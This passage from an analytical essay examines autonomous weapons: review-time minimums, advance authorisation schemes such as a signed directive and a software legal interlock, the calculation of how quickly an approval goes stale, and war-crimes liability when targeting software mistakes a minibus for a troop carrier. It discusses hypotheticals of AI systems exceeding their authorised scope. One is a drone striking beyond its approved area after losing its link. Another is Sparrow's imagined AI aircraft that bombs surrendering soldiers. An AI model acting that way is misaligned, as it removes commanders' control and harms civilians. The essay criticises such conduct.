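| Attack drone | 120 km/h | 167 m |
| Missile just below the speed of sound | 300 m/s | 1.5 km |
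| Fast missile | 1,000 m/s | 5 km |

A force attacking a lorry or a boat can usually wait five seconds. The weapon can keep tracking and aiming during that time, so some of the wait may not delay the attack. But a ship's crew with ten seconds to stop a fast missile would lose half of them. A delay could also be fatal when two armoured vehicles come into view of each other at the same moment and only one has to wait.

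Viteznik concedes that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that engage at machine speed. She replies that US forces already cope with slow data links, and that supervisors of Aegis and Patriot still have a few seconds. Neither reply is very strong, because the delay from a slow link would come on top of the five seconds, and ARI puts the existing windows for Aegis and Patriot in the "low single-digit seconds", so the minimum would slow both systems unless Congress exempted them.

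ARI's stronger answer is that the exemptions and waivers cover such cases, but critics could then make the opposite complaint, that the law would not apply where speed matters most. For Trophy the exemption is reasonable, because the target is a rocket already in flight and its speed leaves only milliseconds, too little time for a person to review anything. The remaining legal question is whether the explosion might hurt people nearby, which a commander has to consider before switching the system on.

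Drones that lose their radio link are a harder case because no operator can review the strike. ARI calls this the strongest operational argument for removing the human, and also the situation in which a mistake is most dangerous. Commanders would need waivers to let these drones attack, probably every day in a war with as much jamming as Ukraine's. Congress would then be receiving regular notifications about a routine practice.

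### Waiting without checking

Even where the minimum applies, operators might wait five seconds and then approve, as could easily happen in Viteznik's own example. An intelligence officer on a destroyer receives a recommendation to attack a fast boat, with a confidence score of 94 per cent. The officer has time to read the score but not to ask whether an intercepted signal really came from this boat, or whether the training data included this type of hull from this angle. Five seconds would not be enough to answer either question. At 50 knots the boat would need more than six minutes to cover 10 km, so the officer might have far longer, depending on the range.

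ARI rightly replies that time is necessary but not sufficient, since no training or display can help an operator who has no time to think. It also says commanders could require longer windows where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous. But commanders can already do that without a new law, and some may come to treat five seconds as normal. The Israeli reviewers of Lavender's lists reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name, four times ARI's minimum, though Kahn and colleagues think early reports that officers had only seconds were probably wrong.

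Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If only one recommendation in 200 is wrong, an operator will probably stop looking carefully. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise identifies over-reliance within human-machine teams as the main danger.

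More time can also lead people to reject a correct answer. In Kahn and colleagues' account of the Vincennes disaster, Aegis correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. They had about four minutes, 48 times the proposed minimum.

A minimum could also be unfair to the operator when something goes wrong. A log showing that she had the five seconds required by law and pressed "approve" would make her the obvious person to blame, even if nobody could have found the error in that time. The officers who chose the display, the training and the pace of work could say they had followed the law.

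The Pentagon could find out fairly cheaply how long a review needs to be. In exercises, testers could insert recommendations they know are wrong, give groups of trained operators 5, 10, 30 or 60 seconds to review each recommendation, and count how many errors each group stops. They would have to repeat the test for each kind of target and display, because the time needed to recognise an aircraft is a poor guide to the time needed to check a house. Congress could then require suppliers to report the results on the model card, and set a separate minimum review time for each use.

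## Approval given before the mission instead of before each shot

A minimum review time is no use to a ship's crew with ten seconds to stop a missile. The main proposal for such cases is advance authorisation. Before an operation, a person approves all engagements within stated limits on target, place, time and number, and nobody then reviews the individual shots.

Armed forces already use something like this advance approval. A captain who lets the crew switch Phalanx or Aegis to automatic approves the system's shots before it fires them. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene.

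*Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), lists limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. It also says that people should be able to deactivate a weapon in time, or that the weapon should disable or destroy itself. The weapon should not significantly change its own mission limits by learning in the field. The draft is not binding, since a UN conference in November 2026 ended without a treaty mandate (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

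### The advance control directive

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander would set out beforehand what an autonomous system may do while it is acting too fast to follow or is out of contact. It is modeled on the advance care directive used in hospitals, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse, such as tube feeding, in case they later cannot decide for themselves.

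Before signing the approval, the commander goes through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. The simulation slows a fast system down until people can follow each decision, and speeds up a slow one, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol. By the end, the commander should know what the system can do, what makes it stop and how to reason about its chances of error.

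Devitt bases her standard of knowledge on medical consent, where misleading or incomplete information can undermine a directive's validity. By that standard, an officer who authorised Patriot's automatic mode in 2003 without being told that it could mistake aircraft for missiles would not have given proper approval.

The document describes the system, the terrain and weather it suits, the permitted missions, the legal duties, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It separates the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorises, and it specifies what the system must record for later review. The commanding officer signs it. Devitt suggests that more senior commanders should understand its main points and accept ultimate responsibility.

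The medical precedent is discouraging. Devitt reports that care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but that a large body of research has failed to link them to outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations cover all the situations that arise. She answers that people can limit a machine to a few functions, and that the machine cannot change its mind about the agreement.

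This is only a partial answer, because a doctor may notice that a directive no longer fits the patient, while a machine that follows its directive exactly will carry on even when the directive no longer fits the situation. Patients also accept risks to themselves, whereas commanders mostly accept them for other people. Devitt replies that commanders risk legal responsibility and lasting moral distress, but the people in the target area have far more to lose.

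### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Devitt's phrase for a looser arrangement based on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. The commander would give a machine the purpose of the mission, the desired result, the acceptable risk and the events it must report. The machine would then work out its own actions within the commander's intent, whereas Devitt's directive sets out bounded actions for a range of scenarios.

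In their fictional example, a robot vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes. The commander picks one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. The vehicle repeats the order back. Later a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves it partway through.

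Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good human subordinate would show. They are right about the ambulance, because waiting could have killed the soldier. But a weapon that behaved this way would defeat the purpose of advance approval. Suppose a drone has permission to attack missile launchers in one valley, loses its link, and attacks a launcher just over the ridge. Nobody made a judgement about the people on that side of the ridge before the attack, and the commander's approval afterwards cannot replace one. A weapon that loses its link should stay within the limits approved before the mission.

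The proposal also relies on team-based controls and holds the military unit accountable. This fits how armies work, but attributing responsibility to an individual would still require an order that names the person who set each limit.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes building the limits into the machine. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a planner writes an ordinary operation order and pairs its paragraphs with software rules. Each rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and the notice it requires. An officer approves the plan with a cryptographic signature, and the system records that officer as the person who set its scope.

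A component called the legal interlock then checks each proposed act against the rules. It can allow the act, refuse it or refer it to a named officer. On a physical system, the rules run on dedicated hardware, so they still apply when the radio link fails. The weapon loses its authority outside the set area, period or target class, and an unauthorised learning update can also cause that authority to be withdrawn. The plan can require both a commander and a legal officer to approve some engagements.

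For each checked act, AULA stores the version of the plan, the interlock's decision and a digest of the input. A digest is a short code calculated from data. Investigators can use it to check that a stored picture hasn't been altered, but they can't rebuild the picture from it. They would therefore need the picture too, but *Law at the Speed of AI* makes fuller "black box" recording optional.

The paper compares the approving officer to an investor who sets prices in advance for buying and selling shares. Each trade can fairly be attributed to the investor, who decided on it earlier. AULA has not yet been tested with weapons. The paper's worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and it leaves lethal weapons to a sequel.

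| Proposal | What the commander must know | What the commander approves | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance control directive | How the system behaves in simulated scenarios, and the likely results | A signed document on missions, conditions and responsibilities | The system's internal processes and surroundings |
| Meaningful human command | What the machine can do and which risks are acceptable | An order giving purpose, limits and events to report | Messages and a mission log |
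| AULA | What each clause of the plan permits | A mission plan with a cryptographic signature | Plan version, each decision, input digest and officer's name |

### A ship defending a harbour

Suppose a warship lies at anchor off a harbour that the enemy has been attacking with missiles. A drone finishes searching the sea in front of the ship at 02:00 and finds no boats. The captain then signs this authorisation:

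| Limit | Wording |
|---|---|
| Target | Objects flying below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second towards the ship or harbour, with no friendly identification reply |
| Area | Sea between 5 and 20 km from the ship, closed to shipping; no firing towards the town |
| Period | Until 02:30, which is 30 minutes after the search ended |
| Number | Six interceptors |
| Stop if | Anyone sees a boat in the area, the radar or identification equipment fails, or the watch officer orders it |
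| Approval | Captain, 02:04, after advice from the legal officer |

At 02:17:00 the radar detects three missiles 25 km away, flying at 680 metres per second. Allowing for the 10-second system delay used earlier, the crew has about 19 seconds to decide, or roughly six per missile. The system checks the limits and launches three interceptors at 02:17:06. Two hit their targets about 12 km out. The third misses, so the system launches a fourth, which destroys the last missile about 6 km from the ship at 02:17:27. The watch officer could have stopped the firing at any time but did not.

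The radar picks up an object flying at 70 metres per second. It is too slow to meet the target description, so the system holds fire and alerts the watch officer, who identifies a rescue helicopter. The officer has time to check because an object at that speed takes nearly five minutes to cover 20 km. In effect, the captain has let the system engage fast targets on its own but left decisions about slow ones to the crew.

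The record should contain the signed authorisation, the search report and its author's name. For each track, it should include the speed, height, identification query, result of every limit check, radar data and software version. It should also show the four launches, the rejection of the helicopter as a target, and the watch officer's name and actions. If debris killed someone in a fishing boat, investigators could ask the drone's crew about the search, the watch officer about the decision not to stop, and the captain about everything the limits allowed.

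### How approval goes stale

The search showed that the sea was empty at 02:00, but it says nothing certain about 02:17. If civilians enter the area independently of one another and at a steady average rate, the chance that at least one has entered is:

chance = 1 − e^(−rate × time)

At 0.1 entries an hour, or one every ten hours on average, the chance of at least one entry is about 3 per cent when the missiles arrive at 02:17. It reaches 5 per cent after 30 minutes and 45 per cent after 6 hours. The captain's signature is still valid after 6 hours if the authorisation allows it, but the belief it was based on has only about a 55 per cent chance of still being true.

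A commander can turn the formula round, and start from the chance of an entry that they are willing to accept:

longest period = −ln(1 − accepted chance) / rate

| Average entries per hour | Longest period for a 5% chance | Longest period for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| 0.1 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1 | 3 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 10 | 18 seconds | 4 seconds |

A duration that is cautious at sea can therefore be reckless on land. If ten people an hour enter a street, an approval that depends on the street being empty lasts 18 seconds before the chance that someone has entered reaches 5 per cent. A Ukrainian drone takes 30 seconds to fly its last 500 metres at 60 km/h.

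The approval period must start when somebody last searched the area, not when the captain signed. Renewing the approval without another search does not reduce the risk that a boat has entered unnoticed. Continuous monitoring helps much more. If cameras detect nine out of ten boats and stop the system each time, unnoticed entries fall to 0.01 an hour, and the risk stays within the captain's 5 per cent limit for about five hours. Fog would stop the cameras from seeing boats, so a camera failure should also end the approval.

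The formula is only as accurate as the entry rate put into it, and that rate can change. Fishing boats leave together at dawn, and people fleeing an attack arrive in groups. If the rate rises to one an hour at sunrise, the same 30-minute approval carries a 39 per cent chance of an entry. Seeing nobody during a ten-hour watch does not rule out a rate of 0.1 entries an hour, because at that rate there is still a 37 per cent chance of seeing nobody.

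The law does not set an acceptable percentage. A boat may enter the area and leave unharmed, and proportionality permits some expected civilian harm if the military advantage is great enough. The calculation gives the captain a reason to choose 30 minutes over six hours, and an investigator can check that reason.

### Fire plans and minefields

Proportionality may depend on facts that do not exist when the commander approves the mission. A ship's captain can judge the risk from falling debris beforehand, because over an empty sea it is much the same for every shot. But a commander who sends drones to hunt lorries cannot know where each lorry will be when a drone finds it, or whether destroying it will still matter by then.

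Proponents can reply that armies have always approved force in advance. An artillery fire plan lists targets, times and numbers of shells, and gunners may fire hours later at places they can't see. Wood and colleagues also cite anti-ship missiles already in service that pick one vessel from a group.

Approving targets before a mission resembles approving an artillery fire plan more in timing than in location. Planners can study a photograph of each location on a fire plan, but when they approve a class of target across an area, they have to consider every place in it where such a target might appear. The smaller the area, the closer this is to approving a fire plan.

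Minefields are a closer match, because a mine attacks whatever triggers its sensor, long after the people who laid it have left. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. It says forces used them much less restrictively than other such weapons, with unacceptable humanitarian consequences that led to special treaties. If someone enters a minefield once every three months on average, the chance of at least one entry within a year is 98 per cent. Mines are therefore a poor precedent for advance approval without an end date. Proponents can fairly answer that a weapon that reliably switches itself off after half an hour is very different.

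The ICRC (2026) wants to confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) also proposes restricting them to military objectives by nature, such as warships and radars. The harbour authorisation meets the restriction on targets and nearly meets the one on civilians. A hunt for lorries would be hard to reconcile with either.

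### Limits that software misreads

Some limits are much easier for a machine to apply than others. A clock can enforce a time limit, and a counter can limit the number of shots. To enforce an area limit, a moving weapon has to track its position, and an enemy can feed it a false one. A limit on target class depends on the software identifying objects correctly. Devitt describes a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when the enemy has only put out cardboard wheels as a decoy.

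AULA addresses this by adding layers of checking. If a weapon wrongly accepts one object in 100, and an independent check misses one in ten of those errors, one object in 1,000 gets through. But if the weapon and the check rely on the same camera, fog can cause both to make errors, and the rate may stay near one in 100. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that such shared failures reduce the benefit. It also acknowledges that a clause can omit something that turns out to matter, and that the interlock does not restrict anything the clauses omit.

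One remedy for doubtful cases is to ask a person, but a harbour crew may have six seconds to answer. The captain therefore has to state in the authorisation whether the system fires or holds fire if no one answers in time.

Simple physical limits leave less for software to interpret. No airliner cruises below 100 metres at 250 metres per second, so limits on height and speed can exclude cruising airliners even if a classifier mislabels them. A friendly fighter could still meet the harbour criteria if it flew low and its identification equipment failed, so the captain also needs to keep friendly aircraft out of the area.

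### How much one signature can cover

A captain who approves six interceptors over half an hour can picture what might go wrong. If each shot has a 1 per cent chance of harming a civilian, the six together have about a 6 per cent chance of harming at least one. An authorisation for 600 shots could be worded almost identically, but the captain should expect about six of those shots to harm civilians.

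Devitt expects armed forces to build up libraries of documents for each system, so that later directives take less work than the first. But reusing them would also make it easier to sign a familiar form without thinking about where the weapon will be used.

She also asks whether a team should share the responsibility, since planning leaves time for several people to take part. She compares this with a proposed Australian law that would make a software company liable for accidents its automated driver causes. She thinks war is different because force is a political act, and other countries need to be able to trace it to specific people. A manufacturer can still answer for a faulty function without relieving the commander of responsibility for the mission.

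Under AULA, each approval carries an officer's name, and officers who delegate authority can only narrow it. This makes a careless approval traceable but does not prevent it, and *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that the architecture does not cover the quality of a person's evaluation.

A navy could require the captain to write down, before the mission, how much civilian harm to expect if the ship fires all six interceptors, and the basis for that estimate. A captain who cannot make the estimate should ask for a smaller area, a shorter period or fewer shots. This requirement would not settle whether a court could convict the commander who signed the approval.

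## Who can be held criminally responsible when no one reviewed the attack

Suppose an army puts an autonomous missile launcher beside a road near the front. Its software mistakes a minibus for a troop carrier and fires two seconds after detecting it, killing six civilians. A sergeant had switched the launcher on that morning and was sitting at its screen. A colonel had authorised it to attack troop carriers on that road for 12 hours. An official at the defence ministry had approved the weapon after a legal review, and an engineer at the manufacturer had trained the software. None of them wanted to hit a minibus or had time to check this one.

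To convict any of the four of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove much more than a terrible mistake. SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists the usual elements: conduct by a human being, a serious violation of humanitarian law, a guilty state of mind, and a recognised form of involvement, such as committing the crime, ordering it or helping with it. The state of mind would be the hardest to prove here.

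### What the accused must have known

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge" for criminal responsibility unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Judges interpreted that phrase in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops were accused of murder and rape in the Central African Republic. The International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009) interprets it as "virtual certainty", meaning that the consequence will follow unless something unforeseen prevents it. This excludes recklessness, which is knowingly taking the risk that harm may follow. The judges reasoned that the drafters could have written "may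 occur" if they had wanted to include recklessness. Two years earlier, in the case of the militia leader Thomas Lubanga, another chamber of the court had accepted a suspect's awareness of a risk as enough, provided he had reconciled himself to the result. According to SIPRI, many scholars now favour the stricter reading.

Other courts extend responsibility further. Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully", and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted a similar standard to include recklessness but not negligence. Some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others leave carelessness to military discipline. National law matters because the United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the International Criminal Court, so their soldiers are more likely to be tried at home, if they are tried at all.

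| The colonel's state of mind | Rome Statute (2009 reading) | "Wilfully" (Yugoslavia tribunal) |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the launcher to hit minibuses | Guilty | Guilty |
| She does not want it to, but is practically certain it will | Guilty | Guilty |
| She knows it may, and takes an unjustified risk | Not guilty | Guilty |
| She never thought about it, but should have | Not guilty | Not guilty |
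| Nobody could have foreseen it | Not guilty | Not guilty |

A known error rate can turn a risk into a near-certainty if enough vehicles pass. Suppose the colonel had read a test report saying that the software takes one minibus in 20 for a troop carrier. If the errors are independent, the chance that the launcher will attack at least one minibus is:

chance = 1 − 0.95^(number of minibuses)

| Minibuses expected in 12 hours | Chance of attacking at least one |
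|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 40 | 87% |
| 90 | 99% |

If she expected 10 minibuses, she was probably reckless. If she expected 90, a prosecutor could argue that she knew an attack on civilians would happen in the ordinary course of events, even though she could not know which minibus would be hit. Her lawyer might reply that any long bombardment is also almost certain to kill civilians. But shells that kill bystanders are usually aimed at something military, whereas the launcher would be aiming at the minibuses themselves. The judges in 2009 did not put a percentage on virtual certainty, so it is hard to say which side would win.

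### The operator

The sergeant almost certainly committed no crime by failing to stop the launcher, since he had no real chance to judge the target in two seconds. Article 32 also excuses a person whose mistake of fact meant he lacked the required state of mind. If the sergeant saw "troop carrier" on his screen and believed the label, he did not intend to attack civilians.

His position would be worse if the launcher had already hit two civilian cars that morning and he had left it on. He would then have had hours to act, but the law is unsettled on whether such an omission counts as committing a war crime. SIPRI explains that the Rome Statute's negotiators rejected a general rule on omissions because they could not agree on its terms. Protocol I does require states to act against grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so.

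An order to keep the launcher running might not protect him either. Article 33 excuses a subordinate only if he was legally obliged to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful.

### The commander, and why a machine is a poor subordinate

A prosecutor would probably look hardest at the colonel, who chose the road, the hours and the class of target. Without proof that she intended to attack civilians, the obvious alternative is command responsibility under article 28. That article makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or report them for prosecution. Under the 2009 decision, "should have known" is a lower standard than article 30 sets, so carelessness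 can be enough.

However, article 28 requires a crime by somebody else, and the launcher cannot commit one because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. The attack on the minibus is therefore not a crime that the colonel failed to prevent. She also cannot punish the launcher or report it for prosecution, two of the main things the doctrine expects of a commander. The Rome Statute applies only to natural persons, and states have agreed in UN talks that nobody should treat these weapons as human.

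Command responsibility developed for people who can obey an order, refuse it or commit a crime on their own account, but a few lawyers would extend it to machines. SIPRI describes one argument that a commander has effective control over a machine if she can monitor it constantly, change its instructions and abort the operation. This describes control over equipment well, but not command over a person. Extending the doctrine to weapons would also let prosecutors convict a commander of a war crime for carelessness about her own weapon, although article 30 of the Rome Statute would require intent and knowledge if she had fired it herself.

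Article 28 still applies to crimes committed by the people around the machine. If the sergeant had deliberately set the launcher to attack minibuses, and the colonel should have known, she could be guilty even if investigators never learned his name. In the Naser Orić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it is enough to show that the perpetrator belonged to a group under the commander's control.

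Commanders are hard to convict even when all their subordinates are human. Trial judges convicted Bemba under article 28 in 2016, but the International Criminal Court (2018) reversed the conviction on appeal, with two judges dissenting.

### The official and the developer

The official and the engineer did not launch anything, so a prosecutor would most likely accuse them of assisting a crime. Under the Rome Statute, helpers must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who knew about the fault with minibuses and kept quiet presumably still hoped that the launcher would hit troop carriers, so she probably lacked that purpose. Outside the Rome Statute, it may be enough to prove that she knew her work would assist a war crime.

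Timing is another obstacle, because war crimes law covers conduct connected with an armed conflict and the engineer may have finished her work years before the war began. A software update sent to the front during the fighting would be much easier to connect to the conflict. Several teams may also have collected the pictures, labelled them and trained the model, without any of them knowing how the army would use the model.

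The official's risk of criminal liability depends on what the legal review found. A weapon is unlawful by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, but the law sets no acceptable error rate. SIPRI asks whether a system that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time is indiscriminate, and finds no answer that holds in every case. The launcher's error rate of one minibus in 20 is also 5 per cent, so the official could argue that the launcher was lawful on an empty road and that the colonel chose a busy one.

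The review could still help convict someone else, because its conditions normally go into the weapon's manual. If the manual forbids use on roads open to civilians, the colonel's decision to use the launcher there is evidence of what she knew. If the official left out the test results, the colonel can say that she relied on the manual in good faith, which SIPRI thinks users are entitled to do. She would then have decided where to use the launcher without knowing about the fault that the engineer knew about.

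### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that for some weapons nobody could fairly answer at all. He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, because of what the weapon is, nobody can typically be responsible for the deaths it causes.
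2. The programmers are not responsible, because the machine learns and makes choices that they could neither predict nor control. They may also have warned the buyer about the risk.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the orders do not determine which targets the machine chooses.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.
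5. Nobody else is left, so it is wrong to use such a weapon.

The first premise rests on respect for the dead and their families, who are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that normally leave no one responsible. He compares them to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control fully but too young to be blamed.

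The third premise does not fit the launcher well. Sparrow says that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, and that an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Similarly, the colonel could not have predicted the mistake about this minibus, but she could have found out how often the software makes such mistakes. Sparrow's argument would remove her responsibility only if the machine acted on ends of its own, and software that sorts vehicles into two classes does not come close to doing that.

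Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose to close the gap with a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machine does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the chain of command already solves the problem by dividing responsibility among its members. Either idea could justify a minister's resignation or a general's loss of command, but would do little to support a criminal conviction, because a person cannot acquire a guilty state of mind by agreeing beforehand to take the blame.

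### Heller's reply

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still lists accountability among the objections to autonomous weapons. Heller, a professor of international law who has advised the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, considers the objection overstated. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers.

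Criminal law already leaves a wide gap for honest mistakes by humans. A soldier who fires at a Red Cross ambulance, honestly believing it is an enemy tank, commits no war crime, and neither does a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral in the genuine belief that they are Taliban fighters. Heller says this holds even if the mistake was grossly negligent, because the crime requires intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. The law treats a machine's mistake the same way if nobody foresaw it.

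Heller also answers the worry that investigators cannot find the guilty person because so many people contribute to an autonomous weapon. Someone who deliberately programs an attack on civilians will probably leave a trace in the system. When more people are involved, at least one is more likely to have known about the fault. Once a weapon has made a certain error, a commander who keeps using it can hardly claim ignorance. Heller concedes one narrow gap specific to these weapons, which arises when investigators cannot identify the guilty person and that person's group is outside any military or civilian chain of command.

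To tell whether a machine has caused a gap, imagine a soldier in its place with the same view of the road.

| What happened | If a soldier had fired | If the launcher fired | Cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust hid the minibus, which looked like a troop carrier | Honest mistake, no crime | No crime | Ordinary law on mistakes |
| The minibus was plainly civilian, in good light | Probably a war crime | No crime if nobody knew of the fault | The machine |
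| The colonel knew of two earlier errors and changed nothing | She may be guilty, depending on the court | She may be guilty, depending on the court | None, or the treatment of recklessness |

The second case is a problem for Heller, who compares the launcher mainly with honest soldiers. A soldier who says he made a mistake may be lying, and a court can test his claim against what he could see, what he said on the radio and how he behaved before. If he recognised the minibus and fired anyway, he is a murderer. When the launcher fires, nobody has a belief about the minibus for a court to test, so the trial can only examine decisions people made earlier. Heller could fairly reply that a launcher does not shoot civilians out of hatred, so there should be fewer such crimes to punish.

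Heller's example of a guilty programmer is also doubtful. In it, a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about the fault, but the programmer did, and Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. But on Heller's account the officer did not commit a crime, so it is unclear whose crime the programmer would have aided. Aiding and abetting under the Rome Statute also requires that the programmer wanted to facilitate a crime.

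The best answer to Heller is probably that software repeats the same mistake at scale. If one soldier misidentifies a minibus, other soldiers don't necessarily do the same, but every launcher with the same software has the same fault. If an army has 200 launchers on roads that each carry one minibus an hour, and the software misidentifies one in 20, the launchers will attack about ten minibuses in the first hour. Many people may already be dead by the time reports reach a commander and put her on notice. Heller accepts that the critical question is whether autonomous weapons will make such unpunishable errors more often than soldiers do. He expects the weapons to do better eventually, but each one would have to be tested to show that it does.

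Heller is therefore right that the law of war crimes has always let honest mistakes go unpunished, and that this alone does not justify a ban. That does not mean governments should accept the same rule for weapons whose error rates they can measure before use. A ministry can test a launcher on thousands of pictures and decide what error rate is tolerable, whereas a soldier under fire cannot know his own chance of misjudging a minibus.

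### What an explanation can prove in court

Lawyers argue about these questions mostly through hypothetical cases. Published accounts of the strikes in Minab and Zaporizhzhia, and of the one that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, describe investigations but no criminal trial. As of late November 2026, the US had still not published its inquiry into the Minab strike. A trial over the minibus would need a different kind of explanation from the one an engineer wants.

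Under article 30, a judge asks what the accused knew when she made her decision, and under article 28, what she should have known. A fact that an engineer looks for, such as which features of the picture made the software choose "troop carrier", helps the prosecution only if it can be connected to a person who knew it, or should have known it, in time.

| Evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|
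| Test report on minibuses, signed by the colonel | She knew the risk, and perhaps that an attack was almost certain |
| Reports of two earlier attacks on minibuses | Commanders who received them had been warned |
| Manual forbidding use on roads open to civilians | The colonel knew the limits and ignored them |
| Settings that let the launcher attack any large vehicle | Whoever chose them accepted attacks on civilian ones |
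| Heat map made after the attack, marking the roof rack | Why the software erred, but not what anyone knew |
| Confidence score of 94 per cent, on screen for two seconds | Almost nothing about the sergeant |

A later analysis of the software can still provide indirect evidence of what people knew or could have foreseen. If engineers rerun the software and find that it mistakes nearly every minibus with a roof rack for a troop carrier, investigators will know what to look for in old test reports and emails, though the finding does not prove that the colonel knew. If the first week of testing would have revealed the fault, the people in charge of testing will also find it harder to say that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Evidence that the fault appears only in an extremely rare combination of light and dust would help the defence.

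For this crime, Protocol I, unlike the Rome Statute, requires proof that the attack caused the deaths. SIPRI warns that opaque software may make this difficult to prove. That would not be much of a problem in the minibus case, since the launch record and the wreckage would show what killed the passengers. It would be harder to prove that an earlier human act, such as a choice of training pictures, led to this classification.

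More explanation could also make some people easier to convict. A colonel who receives a clear account of how often the launcher makes mistakes can no longer say that she did not know, so officers may prefer not to ask. Not asking would not necessarily protect her under article 28, because "should have known" can cover a failure to find out. SIPRI cites an argument that a commander is negligent if she knows about an update that would make a weapon more accurate and does not install it. But article 28 applies only if a human subordinate has committed a crime, so in the minibus case her ignorance would probably protect her.

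### State responsibility and military discipline

The families of the six passengers may have a stronger case against the state than against any of the four individuals. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime, and under article 25 of the Rome Statute, the statute's rules on individuals do not affect the responsibility of states. A relevant breach is also easier to find, because failing to take feasible precautions violates humanitarian law even though it is not in itself a war crime. Putting a launcher that fires within two seconds on a busy road, without checking how it handles minibuses, looks very much like such a failure.

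The families would still need to show that the state broke a rule, and governments disagree about how the law treats malfunctions. According to SIPRI, the United States holds that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment failure is not in itself a violation. Switzerland says that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and resulting harm caused by their autonomous weapons, even when a malfunction is the cause.

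The American view is reasonable for a missile whose fin breaks off after years of reliable service. It is much less reasonable for errors that tests had already measured, because the owners of the least reliable weapons would then have the most excuses. Some experts would ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, which would protect a careful state without excusing a careless one. Responsibility also depends on whether the duty to take precautions extends back to the months when engineers set up the software. SIPRI notes that the duty of constant care covers military operations in general, so there is a good textual argument that the duty can extend back that far.

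Families may receive no compensation even when a breach is clear. Under international law, one government usually has to bring a claim against another, and the victims' government may be too weak to do so or may be fighting the same war. Al-Rawi's family received no compensation, according to his brother.

Military discipline can deal with carelessness that falls short of a war crime. US military law defines simple negligence as failing to take the care that a reasonably careful person would have taken in similar circumstances. An army could apply that standard to the colonel if she didn't read the test report, or to the official if he approved the launcher without asking for one. It could also relieve either of them of duty within weeks. But the army would be judging itself, often in secret, and may decide to do nothing, as happened after the Patriot shootdowns. Losing a command also seems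 an inadequate penalty if the officer knowingly risked killing six people.

### Blame for the nearest operator

Criminal law protects the sergeant fairly well, because he did not know that the target was a minibus and could not have stopped the launcher in time. He is more exposed to discipline and public anger, because his name is in the log and he was sitting at the screen, while the people who chose the software, the road and the two-second delay may have moved to other jobs. An investigator who knows how the attack ended can also easily overestimate what the sergeant could have noticed.

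Sparrow saw a similar danger for officers, whom an army may punish unfairly if it insists that someone must answer for a machine nobody controls. If the army doesn't insist on this, no one is held responsible for the deaths. He thought this problem would persist even when a person makes the final decision, as when a fighter pilot relies on a display that labels aircraft as friendly or hostile. If the label is wrong, it is hard to say how responsible the pilot is for shooting. SIPRI adds that automation bias and confusing screens can keep users from noticing a risk, which makes negligence harder to prove.

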